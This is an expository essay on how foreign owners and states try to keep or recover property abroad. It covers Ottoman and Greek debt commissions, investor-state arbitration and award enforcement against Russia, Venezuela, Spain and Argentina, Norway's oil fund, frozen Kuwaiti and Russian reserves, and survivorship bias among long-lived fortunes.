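The blockade of Venezuela led Luis María Drago, Argentina's foreign minister, to argue that no country should use force to collect another's public debt. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a weaker rule. Governments that signed the agreement could use force to collect contract debts only if the debtor refused an offer of arbitration or ignored the result.

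The First World War did more harm to Ottoman bondholders than the new rule did. When the empire joined Germany's side in 1914, the British and French members left the council. The Administration kept collecting taxes, but holders in enemy countries stopped receiving interest. After the empire broke up, the Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 divided its debt among the states that had taken its territory, and the new Turkish government took back the taxes. Turkey agreed in 1928 to pay its share but soon stopped because of the Depression. Bondholders accepted a much smaller debt in 1933, and Turkey paid the last of it in 1954. Holders of Russian bonds did even worse. The Bolsheviks repudiated the bonds in 1918, and the foreign troops who were in Russia soon afterwards left without recovering any of the money.

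Egypt's bondholders did better, because Britain stayed and kept paying them from Egyptian taxes. In 1904 France stopped obstructing British rule in Egypt in return for a free hand in Morocco, and the Caisse lost its say over how the government spent its surplus. From then until it closed in 1940, the Caisse did little more than pass money on to bondholders.

The Greek government suspended interest on its foreign debt in 1932, while the commissioners were still in Athens. They could collect taxes in drachmas, but Greece had almost run out of the foreign currency it needed to pay bondholders abroad. Bondholders did not get a settlement until the 1960s, and the commission formally existed until 1978.

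## How foreign owners collect from states through arbitration and courts

By the time the commission in Athens closed in 1978, foreign owners were getting another way to pursue a government that took their property. A growing number of treaties let them bring a claim before an international tribunal without having to persuade their own government to take it up. If the losing government didn't pay, they could ask courts in other countries to seize its assets.

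West Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern investment treaty in 1959, but nobody brought a claim under such a treaty until 1987, when a Hong Kong company sued Sri Lanka over a ruined shrimp farm. By the end of 2025 investors had brought 1,463 known cases, including 56 that year, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development.

### From a seized mine to an award

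Suppose a Dutch pension fund owns a fifth of a copper mine abroad, and the government there takes the mine without paying. The fund never ran the mine, but most investment treaties count shares as investments, so it can bring a claim if the Netherlands has a suitable treaty with that country. A local shareholder with the same stake normally can't, because the treaties protect only foreigners. Some local owners hold their shares through a foreign company for this reason.

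The fund must show that the government broke the treaty. Most treaties allow expropriation for a public purpose if the government follows proper procedures, doesn't discriminate and pays compensation. They also cover indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the title but the government makes the property nearly worthless, perhaps by cancelling the mine's permit. A vaguer rule requires "fair and equitable treatment", which some tribunals have applied when governments changed rules that investors had relied on. Investors win on this rule most often. Tribunals found that governments had broken it in about 70% of the cases that investors won, and found indirect expropriation in about 25%, according to UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025).

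After a waiting period for negotiations, often six months, the fund chooses from the types of tribunal that the treaty offers. The most common choice is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Each side usually names one arbitrator, and a third presides. The tribunal can order the government to pay, but it can rarely make the government return the mine or repeal a law.

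Under the ICSID Convention of 1965, national courts can't review the award. The government can ask a new committee to annul it, but only if the tribunal was improperly formed, clearly exceeded its powers, included a corrupt member, seriously broke a basic rule of procedure or failed to give reasons. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts isn't enough. In eight annulment decisions in 2024, committees rejected the government's or investor's application seven times and annulled part of an award once.

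Awards from other tribunals are easier to challenge. Courts in the country where the arbitration legally took place can set them aside. Courts elsewhere normally enforce them under the New York Convention of 1958, but can refuse for a few reasons, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate or a conflict with public policy.

If the government still doesn't pay, the fund asks a court to recognize the award, which gives it the force of a local judgment, and then to seize property. Many disputes end in a bargain before that happens. In 2018 a tribunal ordered Egypt to pay $2.01 billion to Unión Fenosa Gas, whose plant had lost its gas supply. Egypt applied for annulment, while the company went to courts in five jurisdictions, from the United States to the British Virgin Islands. The two sides settled in 2021 by restarting the plant and reorganizing its ownership, with no direct payment from Egypt.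 *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show that an award often gives the two sides something to bargain over.

### Property that creditors can't seize

The ICSID Convention obliges its members to recognize awards, but it leaves their rules on sovereign immunity in place. Those rules generally protect embassies, military property and most central bank assets, including frozen reserves. In 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine navy training ship at the request of NML Capital, a hedge fund that held defaulted Argentine bonds. About two months later, an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship.

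A foreign owner who wins a case against a state has to find the state's commercial property in a country whose courts will let the owner seize it. The law usually treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, so to collect from one, the owner must prove that the separation is a fiction.

In November 2026, creditors with three awards were trying to collect more than €25 billion from Russia and its gas company Gazprom in Finland, according to Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026). One of them, the Ukrainian gas company Naftogaz, had got Finnish officials to seize Russian property worth just over €35 million, less than 1% of the €4.9 billion it was claiming there. The Finnish broadcaster Yle thought the creditors would probably never get most of their money, because Russia had too little property in Finland.

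A special court in Kazakhstan ruled that Naftogaz could collect a separate $1.4 billion award from Gazprom, then reversed itself, The Moscow Times reported in July in *Kazakhstan Court Overturns $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (2026).

### Yukos shareholders against Russia

From late 2003 the Russian government sent the oil company Yukos enormous tax bills, then auctioned its main production business, which soon ended up with the state-owned company Rosneft. Three companies that held Yukos shares brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, and in 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded them $50 billion, still the largest investment treaty award. Two of the companies belonged to a group of businessmen who had controlled Yukos. The third, Veteran Petroleum, held shares to fund the pensions of Yukos workers.

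A Dutch court set aside the Yukos award in 2016, partly because Russia had signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it. A higher court restored the award in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in 2025. In March 2026 London's High Court confirmed that the shareholders could enforce the award, now worth more than $65 billion, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia appealed. That October the Court of Appeal ordered it to provide nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*.

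The shareholders were still looking for assets to seize. Two of the companies had asked Belgian courts for access to Russian assets held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels (Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026)). A court in Washington was considering whether to pause their American lawsuit until an appeals court ruled on a similar case.

### Venezuela's creditors and Citgo

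Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won about $1.2 billion from Venezuela in 2016 over a gold project. It then tried to collect from Citgo, an American refiner that Venezuela owned through its state oil company, PDVSA. In 2018 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so completely that PDVSA's property could be used to pay the government's debts. Other creditors followed, and there were eventually 15, including ConocoPhillips, according to BIC Magazine's *US judge approves bid from Elliott affiliate for Citgo*.

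In November 2025 the judge approved the sale of shares in Citgo's parent company to Amber Energy for $5.89 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Affiliate’s $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* (2025) reported. Amber is an affiliate of Elliott Investment Management, the firm behind NML Capital.

A year later, the sale still had not closed. Venezuela's lawyers called the price "grossly inadequate," and both they and Gold Reserve, a rival bidder, complained of conflicts of interest in the auction (Argus Media). At a hearing in October 2026, appeal judges seemed skeptical of the claims of bias. PDVSA's lawyer told them that the company was preparing to appoint new boards for Citgo and its parent, and CiudadCCS's *Pdvsa prevé nombrar nuevas juntas directivas para sus filiales en EEUU* reported that Venezuela meant to stop the sale. *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, December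 1, 2026) reported that Gold Reserve had asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing a bid of $12.13 billion, more than twice Amber's price. The difference matters most to the creditors paid last, who could get nothing at the lower price.

The American government has had as much influence over the outcome as the judges. Under US sanctions, the buyer needs the Treasury's permission. The Treasury has also stopped a separate group of PDVSA bondholders from seizing the Citgo shares that secure their bonds, most recently until December 18, 2026 (Farnetano (2026), in *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*). An editor quoted in AS/COA's *José Enrique Arrioja to Fortune regarding Control of Venezuelan Subsidiary Citgo Petroleum* says that protecting Citgo from sale gives the United States "big leverage" in negotiations with Venezuela. Creditors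 can therefore win in court and still have to wait for the Treasury to let them collect.

### Renewable-energy investors against Spain

Spain promised high prices for solar and wind power, then cut them after the financial crisis. Investors, many of them funds, responded with at least 51 treaty cases. By the end of 2024, 43 had concluded, and investors had won damages in 31 of those, or 72%, compared with 29% of concluded cases worldwide.

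Most of the owners who won their cases still weren't paid. Lavranos (2023) counted 15 unpaid awards against Spain, as many as against Venezuela and six more than against Russia. The next year's edition ranked Spain as the most non-compliant state, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Spain tops the ranking as the most non compliant state*.

Spain has plenty of money and functioning courts, but it has resisted paying arbitration awards, mainly by arguing that European Union law forbids arbitration between an investor from one member state and the government of another. The EU's highest court agrees. In 2025 the European Commission decided that one award of about €100 million was illegal state aid and told Spain not to pay it. Investors have therefore tried to collect outside the EU. Courts in Britain and Australia have ruled that immunity doesn't let Spain block recognition of ICSID awards, but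 creditors still have to find Spanish property they can legally seize. A few investors have settled for something other than payment of their awards. For example, the owners of one solar company gave up their damages to qualify for a new Spanish incentive scheme.

### NML Capital against Argentina

Argentina stopped paying on roughly $80 billion of bonds at the end of 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered new bonds worth about 30 cents on the dollar, and holders of about 93% of the debt accepted. NML, which had bought many of its bonds cheaply, refused and sued in New York, where Argentina had agreed that courts could hear disputes. NML won judgments but could seize very little Argentine property.

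In 2012 Judge Thomas Griesa put pressure on Argentina without seizing its assets. Argentina had promised in the old bonds to treat them equally with its other debt, so Griesa ruled that it could not pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid NML in full. He barred banks from handling the payments to those holders unless NML was paid too. The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014. Argentina sent the next payment anyway, but a bank in New York held the money instead of passing it on, and Argentina defaulted again.

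In 2016 a new Argentine government settled because it wanted to borrow abroad. NML received about $2.3 billion for bonds with a face value of roughly $620 million. Tens of thousands of Italian bondholders, mostly small savers who had brought an ICSID case together, settled for $1.35 billion.

| Holder of $1,000 of old bonds | Approximate settlement |
|---|---|
| Accepted the exchange in 2005 | $300 in new bonds |
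| Italian saver in the ICSID case | $1,500 in 2016 |
| NML | $3,700 in 2016 |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because holders of the new bonds had earned interest since 2005 and some of NML's bonds had unusually generous terms. But small savers who sued still did much better than those who accepted the exchange, and a fund that could afford fifteen years of lawsuits did better than both groups.

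### How often states pay

These four disputes are unusually large and bitter. ICSID's own study found that states had complied voluntarily or settled in 100 of the 151 cases (66%) where its tribunals had ordered damages, according to National Law Review's *New ICSID report shows high level satisfaction ICSID awards*. Strain and colleagues looked for public evidence on awards from all tribunals and found that investors had received at least part of their compensation in 43% of cases, states had clearly refused to pay in 4%, and the award had been cancelled through annulment or by a court in 7%. They couldn't tell what had happened in the other 46%.

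The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since ICSID included settlements, while Strain and colleagues counted a case as unknown if nobody had announced a payment. Payment dates were often missing too, so nobody can reliably say how long a typical winner waits. Despite its reputation for not paying, Argentina had paid at least part of 83% of the awards that required compensation.

Non-payment may be getting worse. City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses* reports that the number of unpaid awards rose by 209% between 2022 and 2024, and their known value by 31% to more than $83 billion. The Yukos award could account for most of that value.

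For small owners, the cost of suing may matter more than the risk that a state won't pay. A rough estimate of what a claim is worth is

expected gain = claim × chance of winning × part of the claim awarded × chance of payment − legal costs

UNCTAD puts the chance of winning damages at 29% and finds that successful investors receive about 25% of what they claimed. The table uses ICSID's figure of 66% for the chance of payment and assumes legal costs of $5 million, which is plausible for a full case.

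| Claim | Expected recovery | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.5 million | −$4.5 million |
| $100 million | $4.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| $1 billion | $47.9 million | $42.9 million |

On these assumptions, an investor has to claim about $104 million to break even. This estimate leaves out the 17% of cases that end in a settlement, which makes it too high, but it also leaves out the years of waiting. Small owners can share costs, as the Italian savers did, or sell part of a claim to a fund that pays for lawsuits. After winning about $2.35 million from Russia in 1998, the German businessman Franz Sedelmayer spent more than a decade pursuing Russian buildings in Germany and Sweden, which few small owners can do.

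### Whether treaties protect or attract investment

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found that expropriations in developing countries peaked in the mid-1970s and then fell sharply, years before the first case under an investment treaty, so treaties can't explain the decline. Governments had already taken many of the most tempting oil fields and mines, and debt crises in the 1980s made them keener to attract foreign money. Treaties may have deterred some later seizures, but it is hard to measure how many.

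Studies conflict on whether investment treaties bring in more foreign investment. Neumayer and Spess (2005) found that developing countries with more treaties received more of it. Allee and Peinhardt (2011) found a benefit only for countries that investors did not later sue at ICSID. Investment fell in countries that were sued, and fell further in those that lost their cases. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2021) reviewed the statistical literature and concluded that the average effect was close to zero. Brazil has attracted a great deal of foreign investment without ever accepting investor-state arbitration.

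Allee and Peinhardt's result fits Tomz's argument about reputation. Other investors learn from a lawsuit how a government behaves, which may hurt the government more than the award does. However, governments in economic trouble are also more likely to face lawsuits, so the lawsuits may not have caused all the lost investment.

### The case against the tribunals

Critics object that governments pay heavily even when they win. The Transnational Institute's *Impacts of investment arbitration against Latin America and the Caribbean* notes that legal defense can use up significant public money and that many disputes involve policies meant to protect the environment or meet social needs. About 80% of the new cases in 2025 were against developing countries.

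The system is also one-sided by design. Investors can sue governments under these treaties, but governments can seldom sue investors, and people who live beside a mine usually have no claim at all. Defenders reply that governments win 38% of concluded cases and investors 29%. HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026) reports that the share of decided ICSID cases in which tribunals upheld at least part of the claim fell from 57% to 37% in the 2026 financial year. These figures rebut the charge that tribunals always favor investors, but not the complaint about who can sue. A government that wins avoids a loss and may recover some costs. A better defense is that governments already control the local courts, police and taxes, so foreign owners need a remedy that governments don't.

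Critics also fear that governments will drop good policies to avoid claims. Zeph, the Singapore company of the Australian businessman Clive Palmer, claimed $45 billion from Australia in a dispute over permits for a coal mine and power plant. An Australian court had recommended refusing the mine, partly because of its carbon emissions. Defenders of arbitration note that huge claims rarely lead to huge awards. The median award between 2015 and 2024 was $40 million. But a minister has to decide on a permit before a tribunal rules, so a large claim may influence the decision even if it later fails.

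Many governments have narrowed their commitments to foreign investors or withdrawn from them. Of the agreements with investment protections signed between 2021 and 2025, 75% contain an exception for public policy. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela withdrew from the ICSID Convention between 2007 and 2012, though Ecuador later rejoined. Governments have ended 592 investment agreements, according to UNCTAD (2025), but many treaties still protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after they end.

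### Whose power stands behind an award

The main benefit of arbitration for an owner without local influence is a ruling that the government can't dictate. The ruling seldom restores title or control. Crystallex won't get its gold project back, and a pension fund that wins an award for its copper mine will have a claim for money instead of shares. If the government pays, that may be enough for an owner who only wants an income.

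If a state won't pay, the owner has to rely on another state to collect. Judge Griesa could block Argentina's payments because they passed through New York, and creditors could pursue Citgo because its refineries were in the United States. The creditors in these cases didn't need their own governments to send warships, which gives some support to the view that shared law can protect weak owners. But American judges can reach only property in the United States or money that passes through its banks, and the Treasury can still stop a sale they have approved. Russia has shown that a government can hold out for a long time if it keeps its property out of reach and can manage without foreign lenders.

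To collect this way, an owner must also be foreign, at least on paper. Venezuela took land from many of its own citizens while it was taking mines and oil projects from foreign companies. A Venezuelan rancher who lost his land had no investment treaty to rely on and could not join the creditors seeking payment through the court in Delaware.

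## Sovereign wealth funds and frozen reserves

Sovereign immunity made it hard for creditors such as NML to collect, but it gives a state much less protection from the government of the country where its property is. States are still absentee owners on an enormous scale, despite this risk. Central banks keep reserves in foreign bonds and bank deposits, and some countries also have a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that often holds most of its assets abroad.

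### Norway's small share of almost everything

Norway made the first deposit in its oil fund, a little under 2 billion kroner, in 1996. On September 30, 2026, the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, or about 3.9 million kroner for each Norwegian. Most of it came from investment returns. By the end of 2025, returns had added 13,457 billion kroner, while the government had paid in 6,191 billion and taken out 687 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*.

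Norges Bank Investment Management, part of Norway's central bank, manages the country's sovereign wealth fund. At the end of 2025 the fund held shares in 7,201 companies and owned an average of 1.5% of the world's listed companies, but it ran none of them. Outside real estate, it may not hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares. Its real estate holdings included a quarter of Shaftesbury Capital, which owns much of Covent Garden in London, land that once belonged to the Duke of Bedford.

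The fund lost 1,637 billion kroner in 2022 and made 2,362 billion in 2025, counting changes in market prices as well as dividends, interest and rent. The government's rule is to spend no more than 3% of the fund a year, the return it expects after inflation, though it can temporarily spend more in a crisis. In *The Finance Speech*, the fund's chief executive, Tangen (2026), put this year's spending at 579 billion kroner, a quarter of the national budget. If shares fell by 80%, as in the Great Depression, the rule would allow only about 290 billion.

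Norway's sovereign wealth fund provides Norwegians with income but very little control over the companies that produce it. The fund voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025 and supported the board's recommendation on 94% of resolutions, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*. The fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting and explains any vote against a board.

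Even selling shares can annoy a host government. In 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its stake in the American company Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US State Department said it was "very troubled". That November Norway replaced the fund's ethical rules with temporary ones, partly because ministers feared that the old rules would force it to sell the largest American technology companies.

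Norway's sovereign wealth fund has much the same rights abroad as any other investor. It can vote, collect dividends and go to court under local company law. Host governments also have reasons to leave it alone, since Norway is an ally of most of them and lends them money. US government bonds made up about a third of the fund's bonds at the end of 2025, a loan of roughly 1,800 billion kroner. But 52.9% of the whole fund was invested in the United States, and Norway could do very little if an American government decided to keep that money.

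In a letter to the finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, cites a government commission's view that a large state fund may face a higher risk of having its assets frozen or confiscated than private investors do. The bank adds that Norway's fund depends on custodians and foreign legal systems it does not control, and is too big to sell much of its holdings quickly in a crisis.

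Tangen went further and told an audience in August 2026 that no country had ever kept a large financial fortune for long. His examples are mostly of fortunes lost through spending, war and bad investments, so they provide little evidence of how often host governments take such fortunes. Spain squandered its American silver, and Britain sold foreign investments to pay for the world wars. Norway's first state fund, founded in 1904, bought British, French and German government bonds because they seemed safe. It had lost much of its value by the time the government closed it in 1925.

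### Kuwait's investments after Iraq took the country

Kuwait had been investing its oil money through London since 1953. By 1990 it had about $100 billion abroad, and in some years it earned more from these investments than from oil. In 1987 and 1988 its London office bought 21.6% of BP, which the British government had just finished privatizing. The government would not let Kuwait become that powerful in a major British oil company and made it cut the stake to 9.9%, though Kuwait got a good price for the shares.

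Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The emir fled to Saudi Arabia, and within a week Iraq had set up a puppet government and then annexed the country. Iraqi troops held the oil wells and emptied the central bank's vaults of gold and banknotes, but Iraq never got Kuwait's foreign investments.

The United States and Britain froze Kuwait's assets on the day Iraq invaded, so an order signed at gunpoint in Kuwait City would have had no effect in New York or London. They then licensed the exiled government's officials to keep managing the money. The UN Security Council declared the annexation void and called on states to protect the legitimate government's assets. Only Iraq recognized the puppet government it had installed.

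Recognition decided who controlled the assets, because banks had to know whose orders to follow. Suppose a London bank had received two letters about the same shares, one from Baghdad and one from the emir's officials. English courts defer to the British government on who governs a foreign state, and Britain still recognised the emir's government. The bank would therefore have had to obey his officials, even though they controlled no territory.

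Kuwait's exiled government used the money to support Kuwaitis abroad and to pay about $16 billion toward America's costs in the war that drove Iraq out. After also paying for reconstruction, Kuwait had spent perhaps half its foreign assets.

Other occupied countries did worse than Kuwait. In March 1939, days after German troops entered Prague, officials of the Czechoslovak central bank signed an order under German pressure, and the Bank of England moved about 23 tonnes of gold into an account that Germany's central bank controlled. When the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, Sweden gave the Soviet Union the gold that the three countries had stored in Stockholm. Britain refused to hand over the Baltic gold in London, but sold it in 1967 to compensate British people with claims against the Soviet Union, and replaced it only after the three countries regained independence.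 Kuwait's legal title to its assets was no stronger than theirs, but it did better because the countries holding its money in 1990 badly wanted Iraq to fail.

### How a government freezes a reserve

A central bank owns a German government bond through a chain of account entries, without a certificate. A depository in Germany records the bonds in accounts for large financial firms, such as Euroclear in Brussels. Euroclear's own books show which bonds it holds for each client, which may be the central bank itself or a custodian bank acting for it. Interest passes down this chain to the owner, and the owner's orders to sell pass up it. A government can freeze the bond by forbidding just one firm in the chain to carry out those orders.

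The central bank owns the bonds it holds at Euroclear and would keep them if Euroclear went bankrupt. Once a bond matures, the central bank instead has cash in its account, which is money that Euroclear owes it.

A host government can freeze a reserve or take further action against it. The owner loses control of the reserve either way, but its other losses depend on what the government does.

| What the host does | Title | Income | Principal |
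|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes the reserve | Owner keeps it | Builds up out of reach | Intact but out of reach |
| Diverts the profit | Owner keeps it | Goes to someone else | Intact but out of reach |
| Lends against it | Owner keeps a claim | Lost while the loan lasts | Spent, with a promise to replace it |
| Confiscates it | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets in November 1979, after militants seized its embassy in Tehran and took hostages. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981 in return for the release of the assets, but much of the money went straight to banks that had lent to Iran, and less than $3 billion reached Tehran at first.

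In other cases, as in Kuwait's, the country holding the assets disputed who could speak for their owner. In 2011 the Security Council ordered a freeze on Libya's sovereign wealth fund, worth about $67 billion, to keep it from Muammar Gaddafi. He died that October, but most of the fund was still frozen more than a decade later, partly because rival governments each appointed their own managers. The Bank of England refused to release about 31 tonnes of gold to Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Britain had recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in 2019, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges had to accept this, even though Maduro ran the country.

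When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion in New York. Six months later the American government set aside half for the benefit of the Afghan people and later moved it to a foundation in Switzerland. Families of victims of the September 11 attacks tried to collect the rest. In 2023 a judge refused, partly because giving them the money would have meant treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's government.

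Confiscation has been rarer than freezing. In March 2003, as it invaded Iraq, the United States took about $1.7 billion of frozen Iraqi money and spent it in Iraq.

### Russia's €200 billion

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, nearly half the total. About €210 billion of this was in the EU, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026). Euroclear held roughly €185 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). Russia had been moving out of dollars since 2014, but much of the money had gone into euros. Russia could still use its gold in Moscow and its yuan reserves.

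As Russia's bonds matured, cash built up at Euroclear, which deposited it and earned billions in interest. Euroclear had never promised to pay clients interest on such balances, so EU governments argued that the profit wasn't Russia's. In May 2024 they decided to take nearly all of it for Ukraine. The G7 countries then agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and use the profits to repay the loans. By May 2026 Euroclear had passed on €6.6 billion, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026).

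The profits are small beside what Ukraine needs. At 2% interest, €185 billion earns €3.7 billion a year, so it would take about 24 years to produce €90 billion. In late 2025 the European Commission therefore proposed a "reparations loan" that would use the principal:

- Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU without interest.
- The EU would lend it to Ukraine.
- Ukraine would repay the EU only if Russia paid for the damage it had done.
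- The EU would then repay Euroclear, which could pay Russia once the sanctions ended.

If the sanctions had ended and Russia had paid nothing, Russia could have demanded its cash from Euroclear while Ukraine still had it, so EU governments would have had to guarantee the money.

On December 12, EU governments voted by majority to freeze the reserves indefinitely. Until then they had needed to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so Hungary alone could have ended it. A week later, EU leaders shelved the reparations loan because Belgium opposed it, and agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine instead.

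### Belgium's fears and Russia's lawsuits

Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had good reason to worry, because the Russian money at Euroclear equals more than a quarter of what Belgium produces in a year, and Russia could sue both Euroclear and the Belgian state. Belgium's 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union might let Russia bring an arbitration claim, though lawyers disagree about whether a central bank could use it. The Brussels Times reported that Belgium also feared other EU countries wouldn't share the cost.

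The legal argument for using Russia's frozen reserves starts from its illegal invasion of Ukraine and the compensation it owes. By the end of 2024, the World Bank and its partners put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion, well above the value of the reserves. International law lets states take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to put pressure on a state that has broken the law. Some lawyers add that immunity protects a central bank from foreign courts but not from the decisions of foreign governments.

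Opponents reply that countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and that it is disputed whether states that weren't attacked can use them. The loan was meant to meet the first objection, since Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear. But Russia could collect only after paying reparations, which makes the loan look little different from confiscation.

Supporters can also cite Iraq, which paid $52.4 billion from its oil income to victims of its invasion of Kuwait. But the Security Council ordered Iraq to pay, and Russia can veto any such order against itself.

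Russia has responded by putting many Western investors' dividends and cash into restricted accounts, where about €17 billion belonging to Euroclear's clients was stuck. Its central bank also sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025, and a Moscow court has since moved to recover €217 billion, according to The Brussels Times. Enforcing that judgment outside Russia depends on foreign courts. In March 2026 the central bank also challenged the freeze at the EU's court in Luxembourg, as The Insider reported. Russia is therefore seeking a foreign court's protection for its property, though its government has refused to pay the Yukos award since 2014.

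### The search for another custodian

The €90 billion would not be enough. In August 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the European Commission to look again at the frozen Russian reserves, and by September Germany was leading the push. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former German defense minister, and Nathalie Loiseau, a French member of the European Parliament, proposed a new EU body that would take the reserves over from Euroclear. In September Euronews asked whether such a custodian could end the deadlock.

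Moving the reserves could take Belgium out of the dispute only if Euroclear's debt to Russia moved as well. Russia was very unlikely to agree to that, and unless it did, it could keep claiming that Euroclear owed it the money. Belgian officials therefore demanded a "complete and legally watertight solution" covering the liabilities of both Euroclear and the Belgian state.

In October De Wever told the Belgian parliament he was certain the Commission would not propose using the reserves. He criticized the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, for saying he wanted to "take that money", and warned that such talk could have legal consequences. Ukraine's president had just asked for another €70 billion for 2027.

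Talks on the EU's next long-term budget stalled in late November and left a loan to Ukraine unresolved, according to PBS News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). On December 3 the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in *Вести счеты* (2026) that EU countries were still divided and that the Dutch foreign ministry acknowledged no progress. As of early December, Russia still held title to the frozen reserves, Ukraine was receiving the profits from them, and nobody could spend the principal.

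### Whether other countries moved their reserves

If freezing one country's reserves frightens other countries, we would expect them to move their money. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, has said that international investors doubt the EU's ability to uphold the rule of law, according to Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media and Urbain has a company to protect, so neither is neutral. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell some European bonds if the G7 confiscated the Russian reserves.

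Currency figures show little sign that the freeze drove central banks out of dollars or euros. The dollar's share of the reserves that central banks report to the International Monetary Fund fell from about 59% at the end of 2021 to about 57% in 2025, but it had already been falling slowly for two decades. The euro's share stayed near 20%, although most of the frozen money was in Europe.

Gold purchases are stronger evidence that fear of sanctions affects how central banks hold their reserves. Central banks bought about 450 tonnes in 2021 and more than 1,000 tonnes in each of the next three years, according to the World Gold Council. The economists Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found that countries tend to hold more of their reserves in gold after Western governments impose sanctions on them. A foreign government can't freeze gold that a country stores at home,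 and India moved about 100 tonnes back from Britain. But the largest reported buyer in 2024 was Poland, which wants to use Russia's frozen reserves, so fear of sanctions can't explain all the buying.

So far governments have mostly reacted to a freeze. Confiscation might frighten them more, and even a little fear could make it lose more money than it raised. Governments in the euro area owe more than €13 trillion. If lenders demanded 0.1 percentage points more interest on all of it, the extra cost would be €13 billion a year and would exceed €200 billion within 16 years. This is Assadi's argument about the fear of being next, and some European officials evidently believe it.

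### How far title depends on the host

A state's control of its property abroad depends almost entirely on the host government's goodwill. Freezing Russia's reserves took a few days and required no court judgment, and Russia's nuclear weapons didn't prevent it. Taking legal ownership has proved harder. More than four years into the war, EU governments that call Russia a threat still recognize its central bank as the owner of the frozen money, although they want to spend it.

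It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from respect for law and how much from Russia's ability to retaliate. Afghanistan is a partial test, because its central bank could not retaliate. The United States took control of the bank's reserves and moved half of them abroad without its consent, but by 2025 the Swiss foundation had spent almost none of the money on Afghans. Even a very weak owner's principal can therefore survive for years, though the owner cannot use it.

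Norway's fund is better evidence for the hopeful view, because Norway gets its income every year from countries far stronger than itself. But Norway hasn't had a serious conflict with any of the main countries where the fund invests. In January 2026 President Trump threatened Norway and seven other European countries with tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. The fund kept its American property throughout, but such a brief dispute is a fairly mild test.

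Norway can't easily avoid the risk by bringing its money home, because the fund is worth about four times what the country produces in a year. It can spread its investments among more countries, which would help if only one of them turned hostile. Russia had also spread its reserves among several countries and currencies, but most of those countries froze the reserves they held in the same week.

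## Survivorship bias in the evidence from long-lived fortunes

Norway's fund has gone 30 years without a host government seizing it, and the Grosvenors have owned land in Mayfair for almost 350. Such owners are easy to find because they still own something. Judging the whole group by its survivors is survivorship bias, and it can make this kind of ownership look safer than it is. Only a count that includes the failures can correct for it.

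### What a visitor would see after a century

Suppose a country has 100 landed estates, and each family has a 1% chance of losing its estate in any given year. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If h is the hazard rate and n is the number of years, then on average

estates left = 100 × (1 − h)ⁿ

After a century, 37 of the original 100 families still have their estates. Someone visiting the country houses would meet only these families, and might well decide that title to land was safe there, because the 63 families who lost their estates would no longer have houses to visit.

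| Yearly hazard | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years | Left after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 0.5% | 78 | 61 | 37 |
| 1% | 61 | 37 | 13 |
| 2% | 36 | 13 | 2 |

Whether few or many owners lost their estates, the survivors would give much the same account, because none of them has ever lost one. Only the number of survivors would differ, and that means little to someone who doesn't know how many owners there were at the start.

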